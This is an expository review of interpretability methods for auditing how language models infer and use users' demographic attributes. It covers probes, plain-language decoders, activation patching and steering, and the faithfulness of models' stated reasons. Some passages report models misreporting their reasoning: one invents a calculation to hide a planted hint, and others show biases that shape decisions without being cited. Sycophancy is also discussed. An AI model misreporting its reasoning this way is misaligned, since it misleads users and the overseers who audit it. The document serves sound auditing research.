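Neplenbroek and colleagues controlled the clues more tightly by training their probes only on users' opening messages, which either stated an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status or gave no such information. After each message they added a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" and read the activations there. The probes included a "no information" class, so not every user had to be assigned to a group.

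The researchers then applied the probes to 14,000 constructed conversations. In some, the user never stated a group but talked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically linked to one. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Stereotypes could also override what users had said about themselves. The probe for Llama assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the two conflicted.

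The models' replies showed little sign of this when users asked directly. No model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time when asked a question such as "What is my race?" Indirect requests revealed more for some groups. For example, when asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

The added sentence is a weakness because it prompts the model to infer an attribute that it might not infer when giving ordinary advice. The probes were also trained on opening messages but used on quite different conversations. Even with neutral topics, the age readings for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", and Gemma's readings for other attributes became more random. The comparison with neutral conversations makes it hard to attribute the jump from 7.4% to 98.8% to drift, but a single reading from such a probe is weak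 evidence.

### Who the user is, or who the model takes the user to be

Every probe needs labels, and using users' true attributes as labels can mislead an auditor. Suppose a tenant writes like a property lawyer and the model tailors its answer to a landlord. The tenant's choice of words may still leave traces in the activations that let the probe correctly classify the user as a tenant. An auditor who relied on that result would look for tailoring to a tenant, when the model had tailored its answer to a landlord.

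*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's "revealed belief" as the label, where "belief" means only a consistent pattern of behaviour. The researchers ask the model follow-up questions whose answers reveal what it assumes about the user. For example, if the user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan.

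Revealed beliefs are hard to measure in real conversations. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about. For the smaller model, they found two requests that worked for gender, one for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and one for an obituary. They kept only the conversations where both responses gave the user the same gender.

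### Belief self-distillation

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, take a more direct approach by asking the model multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions cover 13 attributes, including gender, income, political orientation, emotional state and trust in AI. To reduce the effect of wording and option order, they ask each question in several versions and average the model's probabilities. The result, $b$, is the model's stated belief about one attribute after one conversation.

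The method then trains a small channel that carries these beliefs between two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, reads the conversation. The other, the student, sees only the question about the user. A matrix $A$ compresses the teacher's 4,096 activations at one layer into a user vector of 128 numbers, and a matrix $B$ writes that vector into the student's activations:

$$v = A\,h_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad h'_{\text{student}} = h_{\text{student}} + B\,v.$$

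Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$ to bring the student's answers as close as possible to $b$. The student is not given the conversation, so everything it gets right about the user must have come through $v$. An investigator can read $v$ with probes or edit it to change the model's belief.

The researchers compared probes trained on these beliefs with probes trained on explicit statements that came before an ordinary task. For example, a user says "I don't have much money" and then asks why people have to file income tax returns. The scores below are macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this over all the values of an attribute, so rare values count as much as common ones. Chance is about 0.34.

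| Probe trained on | Score on explicit statements | Score on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statements | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| The model's beliefs, read from all 4,096 activations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |
| The model's beliefs, read from the 128-number vector | 0.52–0.70 | 0.66–0.68 |

The ranges cover three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The top row matters most to auditors. A probe that is almost perfect on users who state their attributes may do little better than guessing on users who don't. If such a probe did not detect the tenant's politics in an ordinary chat, that would be almost no evidence that the model hadn't inferred them.

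Explicit statements and natural conversation may produce different internal representations, as Holmov and colleagues conclude, but the test exaggerated the gap. The 0.99 for explicit statements is inflated because the held-out examples contained new tasks but the same four phrasings of each statement, so the probe only had to recognize sentences it had already seen. The labels also differed, since one set recorded what the user had stated and the other recorded how the model answered questions about the user. Those answers were unstable, which limits how well any probe can score. On average, only 72% to 78% of a model's answers to different versions of a question matched its most common answer. In addition, more than half of the "natural" data were adversarial prompts from a separate collection, not everyday chats.

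The multiple-choice questions have no "don't know" option, though the one on politics does include "apolitical". A model that has not inferred the user's gender must still pick one. In each of the three models, the average user vector decodes as a male, European, middle-income and apolitical user, mostly with low confidence. A reading of "male" may therefore reflect this default rather than anything about the user.

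To test writing, the researchers took the average vectors for two values of an attribute, such as male and female, and added the difference between them to the model's activations through $B$. They then asked the multiple-choice questions again and counted how many answers changed.

| Stated beliefs changed by | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing through the user vector | 78% | 51% | 44% |
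| Editing the full activations directly | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| A random edit of the same size | 13% | 27% | 15% |

These are the best results from a range of edit strengths. For Llama, the learned matrix $B$ worked better than a random replacement in 85 of 86 pairs of values, so it clearly mattered. But the edits were not selective, since editing one attribute in Llama also changed 37% of the answers about the other 12. If an investigator edited the tenant's politics and the rent-control answer changed, the cause might be a change in the model's representation of the tenant's income or education.

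The test is also close to circular as evidence about tailoring, since the researchers trained $A$ and $B$ to change answers to questions about the user and then measured changes in answers to such questions. They show edits changing a story's protagonist and a film recommendation, but only as examples. An investigator would have to ask the model about rent control to learn whether a user's politics affected its advice on that subject.

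Holmov and colleagues also tried moving user vectors from one model to another, using a rotation that lined up the two models' average vectors for each attribute value. In conversations where the models held different beliefs, the transferred vector decoded as the source model's belief 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. The models evidently represent users in similar ways, but this rate is far too low for an auditor to use an open model as a stand-in for a closed one.

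### Decoders that answer in plain language

A probe predicts only the attribute it was trained on. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead trains a second language model, called a decoder, to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The investigator inserts the saved activations into the decoder's input, where text would normally go, and adds a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Asking the original model would be easier, but models may decline to guess personal details, and developers can train them to deny having information they hold.

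Choi and colleagues built such decoders for user attributes. In their training examples, a system message revealed something about the user, and the user then asked a question to which it was relevant. They kept only examples where the model's answer reflected the attribute, and gave the decoder activations from the user's question alone. The decoder therefore had to rely on information the model had carried forward into the question, because it didn't have the activations of the words that stated the attribute.

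On real conversations from the PRISM dataset, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B matched users' actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender. This supports using the model's behaviour as the label, although the 73% covers only conversations where that belief was consistent enough to measure.

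They next tested whether changing the decoder's reading would also change the model's behaviour. They adjusted the activations step by step until the decoder answered, say, "male" instead of "female", and then let the original model continue from the altered activations. They compared a decoder that read one middle layer with one that read every layer. The two were about equally good at reading attributes, but the model's behaviour reliably changed to match only when the researchers steered through the decoder that read every layer. When they used the single-layer decoder, its answer changed but the model's behaviour stayed much the same.

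As a further check, the researchers identified small sets of neurons (individual units inside the model) that influenced whether it treated a user as French, Indian or South Korean. When they altered these neurons' activity, both decoders' readings changed roughly in line with the model's behaviour, although neither decoder had been trained on such alterations.

A decoder is a capable language model, so it might guess a plausible answer instead of reading one from the activations. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) make the decoder's answers easier to check by restricting what it receives. An encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and the decoder receives only these. The encoder doesn't have the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to fit. The researchers left gender and age out of the system's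 question-answering examples, but with enough training it identified both about as well as a decoder with access to the full activations. The concepts can be hard to interpret, though. In one example with a male user, the relevant ones included the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

Huang and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about large prime numbers and included each answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever calculation, while decoders with full access to its activations usually reported the hint. The decoders could have done this by detecting that the prompt contained a hint. The evidence that the model used the hint was behavioural, since it couldn't answer these questions without it. In a cleaner test of whether decoders can read activations, the researchers added a concept such as "oceans" directly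 to the model's activations for the message "Hi." The decoder named the concept much more often than the model did, and it couldn't have got the concept from the text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method in which one model describes an activation in words, without being given a question, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers later found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. Because auditors don't have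 to suspect an attribute in advance, the method is useful for finding ones they wouldn't think to test.

The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text, though they are more reliable on themes than on details. For instance, one description of a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when it recurs across several tokens, and they use other methods to confirm what the descriptions suggest.

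### A readable attribute may not affect the answer

A probe may be able to read an attribute perfectly from the activations just before the model answers, even if the attribute doesn't change the model's preferred answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example, which also fits the tenant. Let $Z$ be 1 if the user supports rent control and 0 otherwise, and suppose the final activations record $Z$ exactly. The model gives "no" a score of 0 and "yes" a score of $Z - 2$. "No" always scores higher, so at temperature zero every user gets the same answer, even though a probe would identify $Z$ correctly every time.

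At temperature 1, however, the probability of "yes" is $e^{-1}/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 27\%$ for supporters and $e^{-2}/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 12\%$ for everyone else. The attribute now more than doubles the chance of a favourable answer, but the probe's accuracy is the same in both cases.

Attributes can also be easiest to read at the layers where they have the least effect. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama 3.3 70B play both sides of research discussions between people at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor. The speakers never stated their credentials. A probe for the partner's expertise was most accurate at layer 8 of 80, where it reached 79%, compared with 25% for chance and 32% for a text-only baseline. By layer 40, the probe's accuracy had fallen almost to chance.

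The researchers then took two dialogues that differed in one participant's expertise and added the difference between their activations to one of them, at a chosen layer $L$. A probe at the last layer measured how much of the difference got through:

$$E(L) = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}}}.$$

Each $p$ is the probability that this probe gives to the source dialogue's level of expertise. $E$ is 0 if the change has no effect on the probe's reading and 1 if it gives the altered dialogue the same reading as the source. $E$ was 0.01 for changes at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 onward. Changes at late layers also replaced about a third of the five most probable next tokens, while changes at layer 8 replaced hardly any.

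The experiment shows that the best layer for reading an attribute can be the wrong place to intervene. It is weaker evidence about expertise itself, because the two dialogues use different words, and a late change may transfer the topic of the next sentence along with the partner's level of expertise. A small effect at layer 8 also doesn't prove that the model doesn't use expertise, since later layers may retrieve it again from the earlier dialogue. The study used one model and 28 dialogues.

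*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a model can have information it barely uses. In the study, Mistral-7B predicted how 169 demographic groups would answer survey questions. A probe on a small part of the model's activations came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey results than the model's own predictions did, but replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved those predictions by less than 2% of their average error. The probe showed that the model had information about the groups, but a swap test was needed to show how little its answers used it. The same lesson applies to users' details, although the identities in this study belonged to people the model was simulating.

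### A failed probe does not show that the attribute is absent

A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form. Suppose two of the model's activations are each either $+1$ or $-1$, and the user supports rent control exactly when the two activations have the same sign. Supporters are $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, and opponents are $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. If all four combinations are equally common, both groups have the same average, $(0, 0)$. The linear probe described above would give both activations a weight of zero and do no better than guessing. Multiplying the two activations would classify every user correctly, and a later layer of the model could compute something equivalent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that plain-language descriptions may recover such information, though they have not shown how often it occurs.

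A more flexible probe can learn more complicated patterns, so it can more easily infer the attribute from traces of the user's words in the activations, even if the model has not inferred it. This makes control tasks and text-only baselines more important.

Testing a probe through intervention can also mislead investigators. A model may use an attribute even if pushing the activations along the probe's weights $w$ doesn't change the answer. For example, the model may store the attribute in two places and use only one, while the probe has learned the other. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studied this problem using the birth years of well-known people in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had already found a direction in the activations that changes the year the model gives, so if a probe's direction fails to change it, the problem is the probe's direction. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026)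 similarly found that the directions probes identified had no special influence on the computation in a model that solves Sudoku and maze puzzles.

Neplenbroek and colleagues had a related difficulty with their "no information" class. When they pushed the activations towards a user's stated group, that group became the model's most probable choice in more than 77% of conversations. Pushing the activations towards "no information", however, generally made the answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often. The probe could recognize users who had revealed nothing, but using its weights to change the activations did not reliably make the model treat a user that way.

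Before relying on a negative result, an investigator should test the probe on conversations where a swap test has already shown that the attribute changes the answer. These conversations should resemble the ones being audited, with the attribute implied in varied wording instead of stated in a fixed phrase. If the probe detects the attribute in only 40% of them, its failure to detect the tenant's politics is very weak evidence that the model's activations didn't represent them.

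## Removing or changing user attributes inside the model

A probe can show that the tenant's support for rent control is present in the activations, but the answer might have been the same without it. An investigator who has the model's weights can test this with an activation intervention, which changes the activations while the model runs. If the answer also changes, that is evidence of causation and not only correlation.

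### Three kinds of intervention

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The investigator asks the rent-control question with the tenant's profile and saves the activations at one layer, then asks it again without the profile, replacing that layer's activations with the saved ones. If the answer now resembles the one given with the profile, that layer carries information that changed the answer. Patching copies everything that differs between the two runs at that layer, so it doesn't show which part of the profile mattered.

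The second kind, usually called steering, adds a direction $v$ to the activations $h$, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The direction is often the average difference in activations between two groups, such as supporters and opponents of rent control.

The third kind projects a direction out. If $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, then $\hat v \cdot h$ is the amount of it in the activations, and

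$$h' = h - \alpha\,(\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ deletes the direction exactly. Setting $\alpha = 5$ leaves $1 - 5 = -4$ times the original amount, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong, although some papers describe this as removal too.

Even exact deletion can produce unnatural activations. Suppose the amount averages 6 for supporters and 2 for opponents. Deletion sets it to 0, which is further from the supporters than the opponents are. Affine concept editing sets it to the midpoint, $b = 4$, for everyone:

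$$h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h - b)\,\hat v.$$

### Evidence for an internal user model

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to gender bias in language models, with individual neurons as the intermediate steps. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applied it to chatbot users.

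Researchers used probes to measure how users' attributes affected models' activations. To test separately how the activations affected the answers, they moved the activations along the probes' directions and compared the answers to 120 user requests. In every model they tested, moving the activations had the same effects as stating the attribute in the prompt. When they gradually raised the model's representation of the user's socioeconomic status, the prices of the items it suggested rose too.

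Even if a user's remark changes the activations and editing the activations changes the answer, the remark may not change the answer in an ordinary chat. A passing remark might move the activations by one unit, while the researchers' edit moves them by ten. If the model responds only to large movements, both experiments succeed but the remark has no effect on the answer. Patching avoids this problem because it copies activations from a real run.

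### Hints in conversation and film recommendations

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, used patching to study conversations in which users never state their race, gender or age. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote 50 matched pairs of conversations for each of nine demographic groups. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained a cue associated with the group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. The other version had neutral filler in place of the cues. Both ended with the same request for five film recommendations.

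The researchers measured the change by comparing the meaning of the films' plot summaries. They also calculated the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the group and subtracted the corresponding share in the neutral answer. Depending on the model, recommendations changed significantly for four to seven of the nine groups. Cues for Black users and for children had an effect in all five models, while cues for white users had no effect in any.

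To find the layers involved, they copied the last token's activations from the cued run into the neutral run, one layer at a time. If $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions of the next token, each layer's score is

$$1 - \frac{D(\text{patched}, \text{cued})}{D(\text{neutral}, \text{cued})}.$$

A score of 1 means that patching the layer fully reproduced the cued distribution. In the ten highest-scoring layers, the researchers measured the length of the difference between the cued and neutral activations, relative to the length of the activations for the question alone.

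This internal difference correlated with the change in recommendations, most strongly (0.87) for Asian cues in Llama 3 8B. For Black cues, the correlation with the change in plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the models. For white cues, it was never above 0.34. When the recommendations barely change, there is almost no variation for any signal to correlate with, so the weak correlations don't show that the internal signal had faded.

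The experiment also can't separate a user's identity from the topic of conversation. A model might recommend films about Black culture because Kwanzaa came up, without representing the user as Black. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the model infers an identity first.

### Two cues at once

Real users reveal several things about themselves, so the researchers also combined cues for two attributes in one conversation. The cues' effects inside the model were close to additive. A weighted sum of the differences each cue produced alone left an average of 35% of the combined difference unexplained, compared with 56% when using only the better of the two.

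In the three models used for this comparison, the recommendations themselves changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate effects. This may be partly because a list of five films has limited room for changes.

The measure may also explain some of the shortfall. Even two neutral conversations would produce somewhat different films, and adding the two single-cue changes counts this noise floor twice. If the floor is 0.10 and each cue adds another 0.10, each cue alone gives 0.20 and both together give 0.30. The combined change is then 25% below the 0.40 sum of the single-cue changes, even though the cues' effects add up perfectly. In a separate test that subtracted the neutral result, the share of films associated with the first attribute in each pair departed from simple addition by an average of only −0.0007.

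Some combinations of cues interacted. In Llama, replacing white cues with Black ones raised the share of race-associated films by 26 percentage points when the conversation also had female cues, but by only 10 points when it had male cues. Such interactions were rare, with 12 significant in 405 tests, but an auditor who tests race and gender separately would miss them.

### Removing one attribute and leaving the other

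Yan and colleagues then tried to remove one of the two attributes in the three smaller models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They averaged the activation differences for each attribute into a single direction, removed its overlap with the other attribute's direction, and projected the resulting direction out of the activations at a few layers.

Exact deletion had a modest effect in Qwen3 8B with race and age cues, lowering the share of race-associated films by about 6 percentage points. Random edits of the same size produced no such reduction. At $\alpha = 5$ the reduction was 12.8 points, but that setting reverses the signal instead of deleting it. Random edits at that strength also changed the films' plots but did not reproduce the drop in race-associated films.

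Removing an attribute seldom reduced only the films associated with it. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model, attribute pair and target attribute, and reported results for each at the removal strength that worked best. The share of films associated with the target fell significantly in seven combinations, and the other attribute's share stayed the same in only three of those. In the most selective case, removing gender from Mistral lowered the share of gender-associated films by 16.9 points and left the share of race-associated films almost unchanged. In Qwen3 8B, removing gender lowered the share of gender-associated films by 3.0 points but that of age-associated films by 12.8.

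The paper emphasizes that removal often worked better than telling the model to ignore the attribute. With Llama, however, the instruction worked better in four of six cases. In one of those cases, the instruction cut gender-associated films by 7.6 points, while the best removal setting raised them by 1.4.

### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025) had stronger results with job applications in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They used the same method, but the attributes belonged to applicants instead of users. Models were instructed not to discriminate and decided whom to interview from résumés whose names suggested different races or genders.

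With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, the models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

The researchers used a separate set of invented scenarios to find directions for race and gender, then applied affine editing at every layer and token. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, in all four open models they edited.

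The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. The directions came from different texts that signalled race in other ways, so the edit evidently affected something more general than the models' responses to particular names. The edit changed average acceptance rates in unbiased settings by at most 1.8 points, which means it didn't close the gaps by making the models accept or reject nearly everyone.

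Checking whether the two groups' answers move closer together suits an audit well, because removing the right attribute should have that effect, while any disruptive edit can change an answer.

### Adding an attribute is a different test

Removing a signal tests whether the model was using it, while adding one tests what the model would do if the signal were stronger. The two tests can give very different results.

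Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved 27.13% of applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names, and its decisions differed in 22 pairs. The researchers then took the average difference in activations between the groups, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it to the model's activations for 32 approved applications with white names. At the most sensitive layers, nearly all became denials. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for denied applications with Black names rarely produced approvals.

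They conclude that testing outputs is not enough, because a model that looks fair can contain a bias that others could exploit. An automated search supports this concern, since it found a prompt that never mentioned race but led the model to approve 37.6% of applicants with white names and 10.0% of those with Black names. For the original prompt, though, the swap test correctly showed that the names hardly mattered, and the model's response to a signal 40 times its normal size doesn't change that result.

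As a placebo, the researchers used differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. But these differences were also much smaller, and the method multiplies every difference by the same set of strengths. A placebo scaled to the same length would be more convincing.

Steering has also linked a model's assumptions about users to sycophancy. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) trained probes for nine assumptions, such as that the user wants validation or emotional support. Strengthening such assumptions in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters made their answers more validating and more hedged. It had a small effect on whether the models accepted the user's framing and a weak, inconsistent effect on factual sycophancy. If these results carry over to the tenant, assuming that the tenant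 wants reassurance would affect the warmth of the answer more than its facts.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, strengthening the models' assumption that the user wants objectivity made their answers more hedged, perhaps because the models became less willing to give an opinion. The label researchers give a direction inside a model is therefore only a hypothesis about what that direction does.

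Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, show that a direction labelled with a meaning can largely push the model towards an answer letter instead. They built directions from multiple-choice questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then changed which letter stood for which meaning. In one rearrangement, steering raised the score of the originally favoured letter by 3.00 relative to its rival, but lowered the score of the intended meaning by 0.33. Tripathy and Buckmann's model also answered with letters, A for approval and B for denial, so repeating their test with the letters swapped would be a useful check.

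### When a changed answer is misleading

If removing a direction changes the answer and removing random directions of equal size does not, the direction mattered to the altered run, but it may still have played no part in the original answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how an edit can activate a pathway that the model wasn't using.

Projecting out a direction that tracks a user attribute can change a model's answers even when they didn't depend on that attribute. Suppose one activation, $h_1$, is $+1$ for supporters of rent control and $-1$ for opponents, but no later layer uses it. A second, $h_2$, is always 0, and later layers add $2h_2$ to the score for a favourable answer. Supporters and opponents therefore get the same answer. If an investigator projects out the direction $(1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2)$, a supporter's activations change from $(1, 0)$ to $(\tfrac12,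 -\tfrac12)$, which lowers the score by 1. An opponent's activations change from $(-1, 0)$ to $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which raises it by 1.

Random directions would seldom reveal this error, because few of them combine the two activations in this way. A swap test would reveal it, since it would show no difference between the groups to begin with. Patching both activations together would also help, because giving the supporter the opponent's full values, $(-1, 0)$, leaves the score unchanged.

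The problem also occurs in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a case from the earlier paper in which patching one direction reduced a model's preference for the correct name in a sentence by 46.7%, while patching the whole component changed it by only 8%. Such effects are poor evidence that the original answer depended on the direction, though other researchers have replied that the effects can still be meaningful.

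### When removal changes nothing

A null result may mean that the investigator chose the wrong direction, or that another part of the model made up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) named the second problem, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a way to estimate how much of the loss is made up. If a component directly adds 0.5 to an answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

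*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. To complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model relies mainly on three attention heads. Its preference for "Mary" over "John" is 2.57, and removing the three heads changes this by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

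Backups need not switch on when something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are components that push against the main signal all the time. They write such a component's contribution to the answer as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 when the main signal is at its normal strength and 0 when it is absent. A negative $\gamma$ means that the component opposes the signal. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 components responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of those opposed it.

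An auditor who removes one component's signal can underestimate how much a user's details affected the answer. Suppose one component raises the score for a favourable answer by 5 because of the tenant's politics. A second component detects the tenant's politics by another route and contributes $4 - 4\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is normally 1 and falls to 0 when the first component's signal is removed. The second component normally contributes nothing, so it looks irrelevant. When the auditor removes the first component's signal, the second contributes 4, so the total falls only from 5 to 4. The auditor measures an effect of 1, although politics accounted for all 5.

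Gong and colleagues look for backup components by first removing the main components, then measuring how much more the remaining ones matter. Their method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. But an investigator has to identify the main components before using their method.

These studies of backups used names and factual statements, so they don't show how often models compensate for a missing user attribute. Editing every layer and token, as Karvonen and Marks did, leaves fewer other ways for the attribute to affect the answer than editing a few layers does. As with probes, an auditor should first check a removal method on conversations where a swap test has already found tailoring.

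### Side effects and untested models

An edit aimed at one attribute can change much else. Ravfogel and colleagues compared texts generated before and after an edit, using the same sampling noise for both, and found that interventions on gender also altered unrelated completions.

General knowledge tests can miss such changes. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, never fell by more than 2.8 points, but the overlap with the original film recommendations was 76% to 89% after exact deletion and only 39% to 59% at $\alpha = 5$. An auditor should also check how much an edit changes answers to questions unrelated to the attribute.

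The damage also varies by model and method. Karvonen and Marks's edit lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B. Deleting the directions left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, so the researchers used the midpoint instead. At the strengths Cheng and colleagues used in their sycophancy tests, steering assumptions about the user lowered an automated quality score by at most about 10%. Directly steering sycophancy lowered it by more than 50% in the worst case.

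None of these experiments altered the internals of the largest deployed assistants. Yan and colleagues tested removal only in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Karvonen and Marks tested models with up to 27 billion, and Cheng and colleagues steered a model with 70 billion. Karvonen and Marks also found hiring bias in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the weights they could not test whether removing the directions would reduce it. The developers of such models could run that test or give outside auditors enough access to run it.

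## What models say about their use of personal details

Outside auditors can read what the largest commercial models write, even though they usually can't edit the models' activations. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the answer. If a model answering a tenant wrote "This user supports rent control, so I'll put the benefits first", an auditor could see the tailoring without a probe. An auditor can also ask the model directly whether the profile affected its answer. A clear admission is useful evidence that it did. If the model doesn't mention the profile, that is weaker evidence that the profile had no effect, and its strength depends on how often models cite the details that influence them.

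Suppose a model cites a user attribute in a share $v$ of the answers that depended on it, and never in the others. An investigator who finds no citation in an answer should multiply the odds that it depended on the attribute by $1 - v$. A 50% probability of dependence would then fall to 9% if $v$ is 90%, but only to 47% if $v$ is 10%.

To estimate $v$, researchers need independent evidence, usually from a swap test, of which answers depended on the attribute. They also need a rule for distinguishing verbalization from a mere mention.

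### An automated search for unmentioned factors

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. They tested seven models on three tasks: deciding whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. The factors were details about the applicants rather than the user, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models use a user's personal details.

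The search has five steps:

1. Group the applications by similarity and show 30 of them to a language model, which proposes attributes that might affect decisions. It doesn't see the tested model's responses.
2. Have a language model write two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes it. Another model rejects attributes whose edits also change something else. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
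3. Drop any attribute that the tested model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
4. Run both versions and test whether the decisions shift consistently in one direction.
5. Drop the attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

Step 4 uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same decision. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the attribute, and $c$ the number in which it accepts only the version without it. The usual form of the test statistic is

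$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

If the attribute makes no difference, random variation should change decisions equally often in both directions, so $b$ and $c$ should be similar. A model therefore correctly passes the test if its decisions change often but in no particular direction. The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes tested.

The search found unmentioned biases in every model, most of which shifted acceptance rates by 2 to 6 percentage points. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender. In loan decisions, both Gemma 3 models favoured applications written in a formal tone. The search also found the racial and gender biases that Karvonen and Marks had found in hiring, although nobody had specified race or gender in advance. However, a third of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero,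 so the weaker ones need replication.

### Religion in loan decisions

One of these biases concerned religion. In one pair of loan applications, adding one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its reasoning, Claude treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one response and as outweighed by good credit in the other, without citing religion in either.

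Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed, below the 30% threshold.

The 12.4% figure probably understates how often the model disclosed religion's influence. A gap of 3.7 points is about 93 applications. Together with the published p-value, this gap implies that roughly 355 decisions changed, about 224 in favour of the minority applicant and 131 against. If religion never counted against minority applicants, the 131 changes were random, and about 131 of the 224 were probably random too, which leaves about 93 that religion caused.

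The model cited religion in about 44 of the 355 cases. If all 44 were among the 93 cases that religion influenced, the model disclosed that influence 47% of the time. It would then have failed to mention religion in at least 49 of the 93, so the bias was often hidden, but the data don't show that it was hidden seven times out of eight. If an investigator initially sees a 50% chance that religion influenced an answer, and the model doesn't mention religion, the estimate should fall to between 35% (if the disclosure rate is 47%) and 47% (if it is 12.4%).

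### Checking the search against planted biases

Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions, telling it either to hide the bias or to state it openly. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, identified their direction correctly each time, and correctly excluded all 40 openly stated ones. It missed the other six because the AI judge wrongly counted related words in ordinary financial reasoning as citing the bias. In a separate check on 100 responses, the judge agreed with human labels 84% of the time, and most of its errors were also citations counted where there were none.

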